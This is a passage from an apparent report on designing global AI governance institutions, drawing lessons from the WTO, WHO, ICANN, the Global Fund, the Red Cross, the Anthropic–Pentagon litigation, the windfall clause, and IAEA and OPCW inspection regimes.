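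On 24 November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, made the 102nd proposal to start filling the seats, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If each of the WTO's roughly 166 members had independently agreed with probability 0.99, each proposal would have had a nearly one in five chance of unanimous agreement, and the odds against 102 failures in a row would have been more than a hundred million to one.

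The empty seats also weaken the panels, because a government that loses the first ruling can appeal to a body with no judges, and the ruling then never becomes binding. The United States argues that the Appellate Body exceeded its mandate by creating new rights and obligations, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. If that complaint is right, the veto protected a member from judges who were making law without its consent. But it also took appeals away from every other member, even in disputes that did not involve the United States.

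Some members have set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement to get around the veto. Participants agree to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators. The arrangement does not cover disputes with countries that have not joined, such as the United States.

A better remedy is to reverse the default, as the WTO already does when it sets up panels. At the November meeting the United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on American import duties, but it cannot block a second request, because the panel then goes ahead unless every member agrees to stop it. If the WTO's founders had written the same rule for appointing judges, no single member could have emptied the Appellate Body.

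Majority voting or weighted voting, in which some members' votes count for more, would also have prevented the deadlock. A government that loses a vote can still ignore the decision or leave. That threat would be serious for an AI body if it came from the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

### Who pays the World Health Organization

Money can give a member influence beyond its voting rights. Funders can capture an organisation without bribing or threatening anyone, because organisations do more of the work that gets funded and less of the rest.

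The World Health Organization (WHO) has two main sources of income. Assessed contributions are membership dues, which WHO can spend on whatever its members have jointly decided. Voluntary contributions come from governments, foundations, companies and other UN bodies, and most are earmarked, meaning the donor specifies their use. According to the People's Health Movement's *Daily brief 1* (2026), WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of member states, that voluntary money had risen from 20% of the budget in 1950 to 80% by 2017.

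The share has not improved since. The Center for Global Development's *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79*, written for the May 2026 assembly, put dues at 17% of WHO's funding and the most restricted category at 91% of voluntary contributions, up from the 87% that WHO gives for 2022–2023. On those figures, donors had tightly restricted the use of about three-quarters of WHO's money. In 2025, WHO spent $3.4 billion but received $3.1 billion, and drew on its reserves for the rest.

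Earmarking can leave a well-funded organisation short of money for some of its work. In March 2025, WHO had 96% of the money for its core programmes but still reported "pockets of poverty" in some offices and areas of work. It could not fill those gaps with money that donors had reserved for other purposes. Its leaders must also appeal to individual governments. At the 2026 assembly, Tedros wore a German flag pin while he asked Germany to restore funding it had halved.

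These figures show that donors steer WHO's spending, but not that they have changed its scientific advice, which would be a more serious form of capture. Earmarking also has a legitimate purpose, since a parliament that funds a vaccination campaign wants to know that the money bought vaccinations. The European Union conceded in *WHA79*, a statement from its diplomatic service (EEAS), that member states share responsibility for the balance between flexible and earmarked money.

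To remedy this, members agreed in 2022 to raise dues in stages to half of WHO's core budget by 2030–2031. They have since approved two increases of 20%, the second in May 2025, according to WHO (2025). Health Policy Watch's *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget* reported that dues would cover 40% of the core budget for 2026–2027. The 40% is a planned share of a budget that excludes emergency appeals and polio programmes, whereas the 17% appears to be a share of everything WHO received.

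Higher dues help only if members pay them. WHO cut its planned 2026–2027 budget by 22%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, as the United States withdrew and other donors cut back. According to EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*, the US delegation missed the 2026 assembly, and members suspended the country's vote for 2027 over unpaid dues. The suspension is a mild penalty because the US government had already stopped attending.

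An AI body would also be tempted to take funding from the companies it regulated, because they could easily afford it. A fee set by law and owed regardless of what inspectors found would give the companies less influence than a grant they could decline to renew.

Dependence on funders is also a common cause of mission drift, in which an organisation gradually moves away from its founding purpose. Each step can look reasonable by itself, as when OpenAI moved from donations to capped profits and then to ordinary shares because it needed more capital. A founding document offers little protection if the people who want to depart from it can reinterpret or amend it. An outsider with the power to object, such as the attorneys general in OpenAI's case, can at least make them justify the change.

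### Michels and the rule of insiders

In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels published *Political Parties*, a study of European socialist parties, mainly Germany's Social Democrats. He reasoned that if a few leaders controlled even the Social Democrats, who campaigned for democracy, the cause was probably organisation itself. He concluded that a few leaders did control the party, and called this tendency towards rule by a few the "iron law of oligarchy".

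He argues that hundreds of thousands of members cannot debate every decision, so they elect people to do it full time. Those people learn how the organisation works, control its newspapers and set the agenda of its meetings, while most members are busy with other things. After some years, the members cannot easily replace them. The leaders also come to depend on the party for their income and status, which makes them wary of any policy that might endanger the party, including the policies that members joined to support.

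"Iron law" is too strong a term for a pattern observed in a handful of parties and unions. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described an American printers' union in which two organised parties had competed for decades and members regularly voted the party in office out. Printers had strong local branches and many social clubs of their own, so they could hear criticism of the leaders from people the leaders did not control. The case suggests that an opposition with its own sources of information can prevent oligarchy, though the three researchers thought few unions had the conditions for this.

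Diplomats at an international organisation change posts every few years, while permanent officials stay and know the organisation's work. Part of the American complaint about the WTO's judges is that insiders made rules members had never approved. Private bodies have the same weakness when trustees choose their own successors, as Anthropic's do. Fixed terms are the usual remedy, but if board members leave just as they begin to understand the work, the board becomes more dependent on the staff it is supposed to supervise.

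### Rules that displace the purpose

An organisation can also defeat its own purpose without any selfish leader or donor. Barnett and Finnemore (1999), in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, traced some failures of international bodies to the features that make bureaucracies useful, namely general rules and specialised staff. They used the word "pathologies" for failures with this origin, and described five ways in which they arise:

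- Procedures become goals, so that officials choose tasks to suit the rulebook they already have.
- Officials apply one formula everywhere, including in places it does not fit.
- Exceptions to a rule accumulate until nobody remembers that they were once considered risky.
- Staff with the same training hear little from outside and stop noticing evidence that their work is failing.
- Departments develop different views of the mission and pull the organisation in different directions.

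The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, is their example of accumulating exceptions. International law forbids sending refugees back to a country where they would be in danger. Before 1980, UNHCR treated return as one of three solutions, alongside settlement in the country of refuge or in a third country, and insisted that it be safe and voluntary. Over the following years, the agency began to weigh those conditions against other aims, such as helping a peace process. Each relaxation was small, and the agency's manuals and resolutions recorded the change. In the end, more refugees went home against their will, although UNHCR existed to protect them.

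Barnett and Finnemore knew of no study that had examined this process inside international organisations, and they offered UNHCR as an illustration. Pressure from governments could explain much of UNHCR's history, since states that host refugees often want them to leave. Barnett and Finnemore accepted that states sometimes force an organisation to choose between bad options. But government pressure alone does not explain why UNHCR's departments disagreed with each other, with legal staff defending refugees' rights while regional offices were more willing to risk a return.

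These failures are tendencies, and Barnett and Finnemore expected them to be worse where the mission is vague, feedback is weak and one profession dominates. An AI body could easily meet all three conditions, because "safe AI" is hard to define, a prevented disaster leaves no trace, and most of the inspectors might come from the same few laboratories. If it measured success by the number of models inspected, it might keep inspecting them long after the main danger had moved elsewhere, such as to the agents companies run internally. To limit this, its founders could make every exception expire unless the governing board renewed it, and have outsiders evaluate the body's results as well as its activity.

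### Organisations that only hold meetings

Some organisations achieve almost nothing but never close. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 international organisations set up to promote free trade among their members, and rated each one for every year it existed between 1948 and 2013. An organisation was "alive" in a given year if it held at least one meeting and its members traded with each other at least as much as a standard economic model predicts. The model predicts trade from the size of the countries' economies, the distance between them, and whether they share a border, a language or a colonial past. An organisation was a "zombie" if it kept operating while its members traded less than predicted, and "dead" if it was inactive. About 52% of the ratings were alive, 38% zombie and 10% dead.

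Trade is a rough measure of whether such a body works. Neighbours may trade a great deal without its help, or very little because of a war it could not prevent. An organisation may also become more useful in another field. The Economic Community of West African States made little progress on trade after 1975, but it turned to security in 1990 and became known for its peacekeeping. Gray found that such changes of mission largely did not explain the results. Still, the percentages describe economic organisations and may not hold for inspectorates or research laboratories.

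Gray found that organisations stayed alive more often when their staff had real authority and their headquarters were in a city where people wanted to live. The second finding uses the hardship pay that the US State Department gives its own employees in each city as a proxy for staff quality. That pay was zero in Brussels, 25% in Jakarta and 50% in Freetown.

Governments might put organisations they care little about in unattractive places, but Gray responds that cities change after the choice is made. CARICOM, the Caribbean trade organisation, put its offices in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was about as prosperous as its neighbours. Guyana later fell behind and crime rose, and a review that CARICOM commissioned found that it no longer attracted the "cream of the crop".

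Of 561 international organisations created since 1815, 218 have ceased to exist. *What Kills International Organizations?*, which covers the two centuries to 2016, identifies outside shocks as a leading cause. Peacetime reviews seem less likely to close organisations. When WHO's members considered a review of the world's health organisations in 2026, the draft resolution barred the review from proposing mergers or changes to any organisation's mandate. The Center for Global Development suspected that late lobbying was behind the restriction.

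Gray has since proposed comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record, to tell a temporary lull from real decline. Founders could also set an expiry date, so that members must vote to keep the organisation going. But if renewal required consensus, a single government could close the organisation by refusing.

### Which forms are most exposed

Companies, nonprofits and intergovernmental bodies share most of these failures, though in different forms:

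| | Company | Nonprofit | Intergovernmental body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do orders fade through the layers? | Yes | Yes | Yes, and staff may also feel loyal to their home governments |
| Can one member block the rest? | Rarely, since a majority usually decides | Rarely, for the same reason | Often, where decisions need consensus |
| Which funders have influence? | Investors, by design | Large donors | Rich states and foundations |
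| Which insiders can entrench themselves? | Founders with special shares | Directors who choose their successors | Permanent officials |
| Do rules displace the purpose? | Yes, but lost customers give a warning | Yes | Yes |
| Can it survive without being useful? | Not for long, unless it has cash or a protected market | Yes, on an endowment | Yes, on small dues |

Deadlock by veto occurs mainly in intergovernmental bodies, because states rarely accept new obligations without their consent. A buyer can take over a company and change its purpose. Nonprofits avoid this risk, but they lack owners who would notice waste.

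### What size makes possible

A small body avoids many of these problems but may be too weak to do the job. Barnett and Finnemore, despite their criticism, pointed out that specialisation lets an organisation handle problems too complex for one person. An AI inspectorate would need people who understand cyberattacks, biology, chip supply and the law of many countries, and a staff of thirty could hardly cover all of that. Pooled money also lets an organisation act faster. WHO keeps a contingency fund for emergencies that often lets it respond to an outbreak within 24 hours, before an appeal could be organised.

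A large membership can also protect an organisation from the loss of any one member. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that some withdrawals hasten an organisation's death, but that the exit of a region's dominant power can prompt reform or make the remaining members more committed. WHO has so far survived the American departure. Devex's *WHO secures 60% of base budget for the next two years* reports that when members approved the second increase in dues in 2025, WHO had secured 60% of its core budget for the next two years, compared with 50% at the same stage two years earlier. The comparison somewhat overstates WHO's improvement, because it had just cut the budget. A year later the funding gap was down to 15%.

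This protection depends more on how evenly members share the costs than on how many members there are. If twenty states pay equal dues and one leaves, the organisation loses 5% of its income. If one of 190 member states pays a fifth of the total and leaves, the organisation loses 20%. An AI body with members on every continent would also be vulnerable if one or two of them supplied most of its money, computing power and experts.

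## What would private bodies have to change to govern worldwide?

Suppose a private organisation in San Francisco rules that hospitals should not let an AI agent prescribe drugs until it passes a certain test, and Kenya's health ministry must decide whether to follow the rule. Kenyans did not choose the organisation's board, cannot see its evidence and have nowhere to appeal. The organisation could change all of this by rewriting its charter and signing new contracts. But it would still be subject to the US government, which might worry the ministry more.

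### Separating the rules from the sales

A body that writes rules for AI should not also sell AI, whatever its legal form. If the San Francisco organisation had its own prescribing agent, it could design a test that its agent passes and a competitor's fails, and the ministry would have reason to doubt even a fair test.

In the 1990s, the US stockbrokers' association, the National Association of Securities Dealers, owned the Nasdaq stock market and also policed the dealers who traded on it. In 1996 the federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, found that the association had failed to enforce its rules properly against dealers who kept trading costs high for investors. The association moved its policing into a separate subsidiary and later sold the market.

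An AI company could likewise found a rule-making body and give up control of it. The company would have to lose the power to appoint the body's directors, cut its budget or close it. Developers would still need to advise the body, because they know their models best, but they should not vote on its rules. The SEC backed the stockbrokers' reform, but no regulator can force such a separation on AI companies in every country.

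### What each legal form would have to change

An ordinary corporation would have to change the most. Even if Kenyans elected some of its directors, those directors would owe their fiduciary duty to shareholders, so the corporation would first have to become a public benefit corporation (PBC) or a nonprofit. The main changes for each form are these:

| | Ordinary corporation | Nonprofit | PBC |
|---|---|---|---|
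| Membership | Create a class of shares for representatives of people abroad | Admit members from abroad | Create a class of shares for representatives of people abroad |
| Voting | Let that class elect most directors, and give all directors a public duty | Let members elect the board, if it now chooses its own successors | Let that class elect most directors |
| Funding | Give the rule-making body money that the company cannot take back | Limit each donor's share of the budget | Give the rule-making body money that the company cannot take back |
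| Disclosure | Publish incidents and test results, and admit outside inspectors | Publish the evidence for each rule and the source of every large gift | Publish incidents, test results and an audited benefit statement, and admit outside inspectors |
| Appeal | Let outsiders take it to arbitration | Let outsiders take it to arbitration, since an attorney general need not act for them | Let outsiders take it to arbitration, since only shareholders can enforce the directors' duty |
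| Amendment | Give outsiders a veto over changes to the charter | Require members' consent to change the purpose | Give outsiders a veto that also covers giving up PBC status |

Company law already allows most of the changes private bodies would need. Anthropic's trust holds a single share that elects most of the company's directors, and a charter could give a similar share to an assembly of people from many countries. Deciding who should sit in the assembly is harder. If every government has a seat, the organisation starts to resemble an intergovernmental body, with some of the same deadlocks. Charities and user groups could hold the seats instead, but somebody would have to decide which groups represent a country such as Kenya.

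An endowment would protect the body's income better than yearly fees would. If the developers paid in $2 billion at the start and the body spent 4% of that each year, it would have $80 million a year regardless of what its inspectors found. Once the developers had paid, they would lose their financial hold over the body, though a large endowment can also keep a useless organisation running.

The clothing industry offers a precedent for the right of appeal. After the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, over 200 brands signed a safety agreement with trade unions. The agreement let the unions take a brand to binding arbitration, and courts in most countries will enforce an arbitrator's award under a 1958 treaty. In 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle such a case, mostly for factory repairs. An AI company could give the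 same right to foreign governments or patients' groups. But the brands signed under intense public pressure, and AI companies may not agree to such terms without similar pressure.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Even with all these changes, a private body would still be under the legal power of its home country's government. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense shows how a government can use that power.

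US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, because it thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible in surveillance. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the talks in detail.

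On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created with hostile actors such as foreign spies in mind. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied both that Claude was too dangerous for the government to use and that it was too important for the government to do without.

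Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

Anthropic won the first case on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She found no reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its models. The two restrictions were only contract terms, and the company had no technical way to reach or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it. The day after the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator had emailed Dario Amodei to say "we are very close here". Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according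 to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The outcomes differed partly because the two laws are worded differently. Lin's case depended on what an "adversary" might do to sabotage or subvert a military system. The other law also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system, and the majority held that manipulation does not require a bad motive. Under that reading, a supplier that openly insists on limits in its contract can count as a risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant only deliberate subversion by deception.

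CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) sets out and criticises this reasoning. CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The majority feared that an overly constrained model might stop working in the middle of a military operation. That fear is reasonable for some AI products, but less so for a restriction that exists only in writing. The two courts also disagreed about motive, since the appeals court rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted.

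On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argues that the ruling leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

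For now the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its supply chain, while other federal agencies are free to use Claude. Two conflicting rulings in April had much the same effect. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote then that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. He has a point, since American voters can replace a president but have no vote on Anthropic's board, and few governments would let a supplier decide how their armed forces fight. Kenya's ministry could accept that argument and still conclude that it should not take orders from a body that Washington can threaten as it has threatened Anthropic.

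### Why a charter cannot solve it

A charter sets out whom directors must serve and what shareholders may do. It does not bind the government, whose laws give the charter its force. Anthropic's status as a PBC may have helped its directors refuse the Pentagon, but it did not protect the company from the penalty, which Anthropic says has cost it billions of dollars in business.

Stronger wording would not have helped, because a company must obey a valid order under the Defense Production Act to serve the US military first, even if its charter promises every country equal treatment. The courts offer some protection, as Lin's ruling showed, but they also defer to the government on national security. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed the needs of the military against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". If that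 company had also been making safety rules for other countries, the harm would have spread much further, and the judges might still have put the military first.

Moving abroad would only replace one home state with another. A US developer that reincorporated in Switzerland would come under Swiss law, and the United States would keep its power over any staff, data centres and chips that stayed behind. Splitting the company among several countries would prevent any one government from controlling all of it, but each would still control a part. Only a state can exempt an organisation from that state's laws, usually through a treaty or a headquarters agreement with the organisation. States have good reason not to give such immunity to a company that sells AI, because people injured by its products might then be unable to sue.

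### ICANN and the power to remove directors

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names and numbers worldwide, so that each address leads to the same place for everyone. From ICANN's founding in 1998, the US Commerce Department supervised it under a contract and had to approve every change to the master list of top-level domains, such as .org and Kenya's .ke.

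Other governments disliked this arrangement, especially after Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about US surveillance. In 2014 the department offered to give up its role, provided that no government or intergovernmental body replaced it. It let the contract expire on 1 October 2016, after a judge in Texas refused a request from four US states to stop the handover.

ICANN's users then needed another way to control its board. The bylaws now give that power to the Empowered Community, an association of five groups. These represent the registries that hand out numerical addresses, the managers of country domains, organisations concerned with generic domains such as .com, individual internet users, and governments.

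A nominating committee picks eight of the 16 voting directors, the first four groups pick another seven, and the chief executive holds the last seat. At least three of the five groups must agree to remove a director the committee picked, and no more than one may object. A group needs a three-quarters vote to recall a director it picked itself. If four groups agree and no more than one objects, they can dismiss the whole board except the chief executive. The community can also reject budgets, and the most important bylaws cannot change without its consent. It can go to court in California to enforce these powers. The community has apparently never removed a director, so nobody knows how well the process would work in a real dispute.

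ICANN's narrow job has helped governments accept it. It does not decide what websites may publish, and it enforces its policies mainly through contracts with companies that manage or sell domain names. In 2022 it refused Ukraine's request to cut off Russia's internet domains, saying it had to stay neutral. But its home state still had influence over it after the 2016 handover. In 2020 California's attorney general urged ICANN to block the sale of the .org registry to a private equity firm for about $1.1 billion, and ICANN's board did so two weeks later. Many charities around the world also opposed the sale, so the intervention may well have served them, but no foreign official had the same standing with ICANN.

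An AI rule-maker could copy the Empowered Community almost unchanged, but it would lack ICANN's leverage over companies. A registry that left the common list would lose its customers, because most people's browsers could no longer find those customers' websites, so it has a reason to keep to the list even when nobody checks. In the two-company game of AI developers, by contrast, a company gained $3 billion by breaking the agreement.

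Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* suggests creating a similar hold artificially. Many customers use AI models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. Under this plan, high-risk models would need a licensed API, perhaps with an address under a new domain, .aiapi. A developer that broke the rules could lose its licence. States, companies, researchers and civil society would run the organisation together, with rotating seats, public comment and rights of appeal to prevent capture. Companies would help regulate APIs but could not decide alone which risks count.

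The plan would cover models that companies rent out, but Bayer acknowledges that developers could bypass it with unregistered APIs or closed systems. A licence for public access would not cover internal models, such as the one behind the Medicare breach, and it would do little to control a model that anybody can download. With trillions of dollars at stake, a large developer might also refuse to join unless governments or major customers insisted on the licence.

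### The Global Fund's two-sided board

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, a Swiss foundation set up in 2002, has secured more legal protection in its home state than ICANN has. Under a 2004 agreement, Switzerland treats it much like an international organisation, with immunity from most lawsuits and from searches. President George W. Bush gave it similar protection in the United States in 2006. It remains a private foundation in form, but states granted these protections and could take them away.

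The Fund's board has 20 voting seats in two equal groups. One group consists of eight donor governments, one private foundation and one company representative. The other consists of seven developing-country governments and three representatives of charities and affected communities. The board tries to reach consensus, but if it votes, a proposal needs two-thirds of each group, which is seven of the ten members when everyone is present. A plan supported by all ten members of the donor group and six of the other group would therefore fail, even with 16 of the 20 votes.

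This rule protects recipients from richer members who could otherwise buy influence, and it is a large part of why they accept the Fund's authority. It also helps that the Fund offers money on conditions, and a country that dislikes them can decline the grant. The Fund cannot order a government to treat anyone, and it cannot force donors to pay. In 2025 it cut $1.43 billion from grants it had already approved because it could no longer count on all the money donors had promised.

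An AI rule-maker could use the same voting system, with countries that build frontier AI in one group and countries that only use it in the other. Neither group could then impose a rule on the other. But four members of either group could block a safety rule, so developers would need to win over only four members to stop it. Companies hold one seat in 20 at the Global Fund, which mostly distributes donors' money. They would fight much harder for influence over a body that could delay a product worth billions.

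### The Red Cross and the Geneva Conventions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has more authority than the usual standards of representation would justify. The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every widely recognised state has joined, give its delegates the right to visit prisoners of war and speak to them without witnesses. But the ICRC is a private association under Swiss law, founded in 1863, and its governing assembly has at most 25 members, all Swiss, who choose their own successors.

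States accept this because the ICRC helps people on every side of a war and usually reports its findings only to the authorities in charge. A government that lets delegates into its prison camps can expect to hear complaints in private, and it wants the enemy to let them into its camps too. The ICRC also has a long record of this work and has nothing to sell to either side.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a treaty right to visit prisoners of war, but it cannot make a state respect that right. In July 2022 an explosion killed about 50 Ukrainian prisoners of war at Olenivka, in Russian-occupied Ukraine. The ICRC asked for access to the site and the wounded, but Russia did not grant it in the weeks that followed.

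States could name a private evaluator in an AI treaty in the same way and give its staff the right to visit developers. Keeping the visits confidential might persuade companies to admit the evaluator, because trade secrets would be less likely to leak and investors less likely to be upset. But the public would learn less, which matters more with AI than with prison visits if the danger reaches people outside the company. An AI company could not take the ICRC's place. Belligerents trust the ICRC partly because it has no stake in who wins, whereas a developer could gain a great deal from seeing inside a competitor's laboratory.

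### Promises to share the profits

Some proposals would give people abroad a share of AI's profits. The best-known is *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues. Under it, an AI company would promise now to give away part of its profits if they ever passed a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output. That is currently about $1.2 trillion a year, far more than any company has ever earned.

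If the clause took 20% of annual profit above $1.2 trillion, a company with $100 billion in profit would owe nothing. A company with $2 trillion would owe 20% of the last $800 billion, or $160 billion, about 47 times what the World Health Organization spent in 2025. If the company thinks it has a 1% chance of ever earning that much in a year, the expected cost of the promise for that year is $1.6 billion. O'Keefe and his colleagues argued that these low odds make the clause cheap to sign early, and that US law would probably let directors sign it because courts allow corporate giving that brings the company goodwill.

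A company that promises to share windfall profits may change its mind as the payment comes closer. OpenAI's caps on investors' profits worked much like a windfall clause, and the company removed them in 2025, before any investor had reached them. A contract with outsiders who could take the company to arbitration would be harder to abandon, but a company that earned more than most countries might be able to resist or outlast them.

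A company could also keep its reported profit below the threshold by spending its income on more data centres, which would increase its power while it owed nothing, or by moving earnings to a partner that had never signed. O'Keefe and his colleagues recognised that the clause would need rules against such evasion. Auditors would have to see the whole corporate group's accounts, much as tax inspectors do, but they would lack inspectors' legal powers.

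Governments might object as well, and a company's home state would have the first claim through its taxes. Sam Altman's *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) proposed a tax under which large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, into a fund for all adult citizens of the United States. Kenyans, for example, would receive nothing. A global clause would include them, but somebody would have to decide whether the money went to governments, charities or individuals. Companies might prefer recipients who did not criticise them.

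The clause could also work against safety. A health ministry that expected billions from a developer's success might hesitate to support a rule that slowed that developer. To reduce this conflict, an independent fund could pool payments from all the developers and distribute them by a fixed formula, so that no country's share depended on how it treated a particular company. Even then, the recipients would have no say in which models the companies released.

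## How would an international agency set and inspect safety standards?

Because a home government can overrule a private rule-maker, many proposals call for states to create an AI agency together. In the best-known version, the agency would send inspectors to AI companies, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends them to nuclear plants. In an alternative design, each country's own regulator would inspect the companies, and the agency would check the regulators.

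### OpenAI's proposal of 2023

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning future AI far more capable than even AGI, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). An international authority could inspect the systems of any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, test whether models met safety standards and restrict their release. Smaller projects would need no licence, and each country would still decide what an AI may say.

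The three founders left most of the design open, including which states would belong, how those states would vote, who would pay, and what would happen to a company or government that turned the inspectors away. They suggested only that companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily and that individual countries could then make it law.

OpenAI has since added a little detail. In May 2026 it backed a US-led body that would include China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. In September Altman asked the UN Security Council for common standards on testing, risk assessment and human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026). He also wanted rapid reporting of incidents. These requests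 are more modest than a call for an authority that can stop a release.

### How the IAEA caught North Korea

The IAEA, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, has about 180 member states and 2,500 staff. Its regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, of which the United States owes about a quarter. Roughly €150 million goes on checking that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. A few hundred inspectors make some 3,000 visits a year to about 1,300 sites. The agency's dealings with North Korea show each step of the process:

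1. Agreement. A state that renounces nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 must sign a safeguards agreement, which gives the agency the right to check its nuclear material. North Korea's took effect in 1992.
2. Declaration. The state lists its nuclear material and describes its facilities. North Korea declared that it had extracted plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, only once, and less than 100 grams of it.
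3. Inspection. Inspectors compare the declaration with the plant's records, weigh and measure material, take samples, and leave seals and cameras behind. Samples from North Korea indicated that it had extracted plutonium at least three times.
4. Finding. The agency asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. It may do so when the information it has is insufficient, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains. North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the agency's 35-member Board of Governors found that it had broken its agreement.
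5. Referral. The board reports violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. In 1993 the Council merely called on North Korea to cooperate.

North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The inspectors had exposed a false declaration within a year of their first visit, so the failure lay with the governments that had to act on it.

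Inspections succeeded in South Africa, which had secretly built six nuclear bombs, then dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. Inspectors compared years of production records with the enriched uranium that remained, visited the former weapons sites, and found no sign that the government had kept anything back. The government had decided to disarm and let inspectors go wherever they asked, which made their job far easier than in North Korea.

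The agency also failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before the Gulf War of 1991, even though its inspectors regularly visited the country's declared facilities and part of the programme was carried out elsewhere on the same site. In response, the agency drew up the Additional Protocol in 1997, which gives inspectors access to undeclared places at short notice. States can decline to sign it, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the most worrying states can therefore avoid the most intrusive inspections. Even where inspectors have a right of access, they may be unable to use it in a crisis. In June 2026 the agency still had no access to the Iranian nuclear sites that the United States and Israel had bombed, according to Arab News' *US draft resolution at IAEA demands Iran open up on sites* (2026).

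### What a sample can reveal

Inspectors can have a good chance of detecting cheating without checking everything. Suppose a store holds 300 containers of uranium and its operator has secretly emptied ten of them. If inspectors weigh 60 containers at random, they have an 80% chance of missing any given empty one. Their chance of missing all ten is about 0.8^10, or 11%, so they have an 89% chance of finding at least one. If the operator had emptied only one container, the inspectors would have a 20% chance of finding it.

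Random checks work best against cheating that leaves many traces. A large secret training run would use thousands of chips for weeks or months, so inspectors would have a fair chance of detecting it. A stolen copy of a finished model would be harder to find because it might be stored on a single disk.

### An IAEA for AI in five phases

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out how to build an AI equivalent of the IAEA in stages. Like the IAEA, this International AI Agency would set standards, check compliance, and spread the technology's benefits. Access to those benefits would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also presents the IAEA's combination of strict inspections and technical help as a strength.

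Government institutes would first test new models, then share methods and data, and then agree on common safeguards at international summits. In the fourth phase, the agency would monitor compliance, starting with simple checks such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. Inspectors would enter data centres only in the fifth phase. Belfield took this gradual approach from the IAEA, whose first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

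Belfield would let only states with approved regulation import the most advanced AI chips, which would give states a further reason to comply. The NPT supports the IAEA in a similar way.

### Twelve hours' notice

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a stronger rule on surprise visits than the IAEA's. Any member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on the suspected state's territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 500 staff and spends roughly €80 million a year, then sends a team. The suspected state has no right to refuse and may get only twelve hours' notice before the team lands. It can cover equipment or keep inspectors out of particular rooms to protect secrets, but it must then try to answer their suspicions another way.

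The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within twelve hours. Inspections therefore go ahead by default, just as dispute panels are set up by default at the World Trade Organization.

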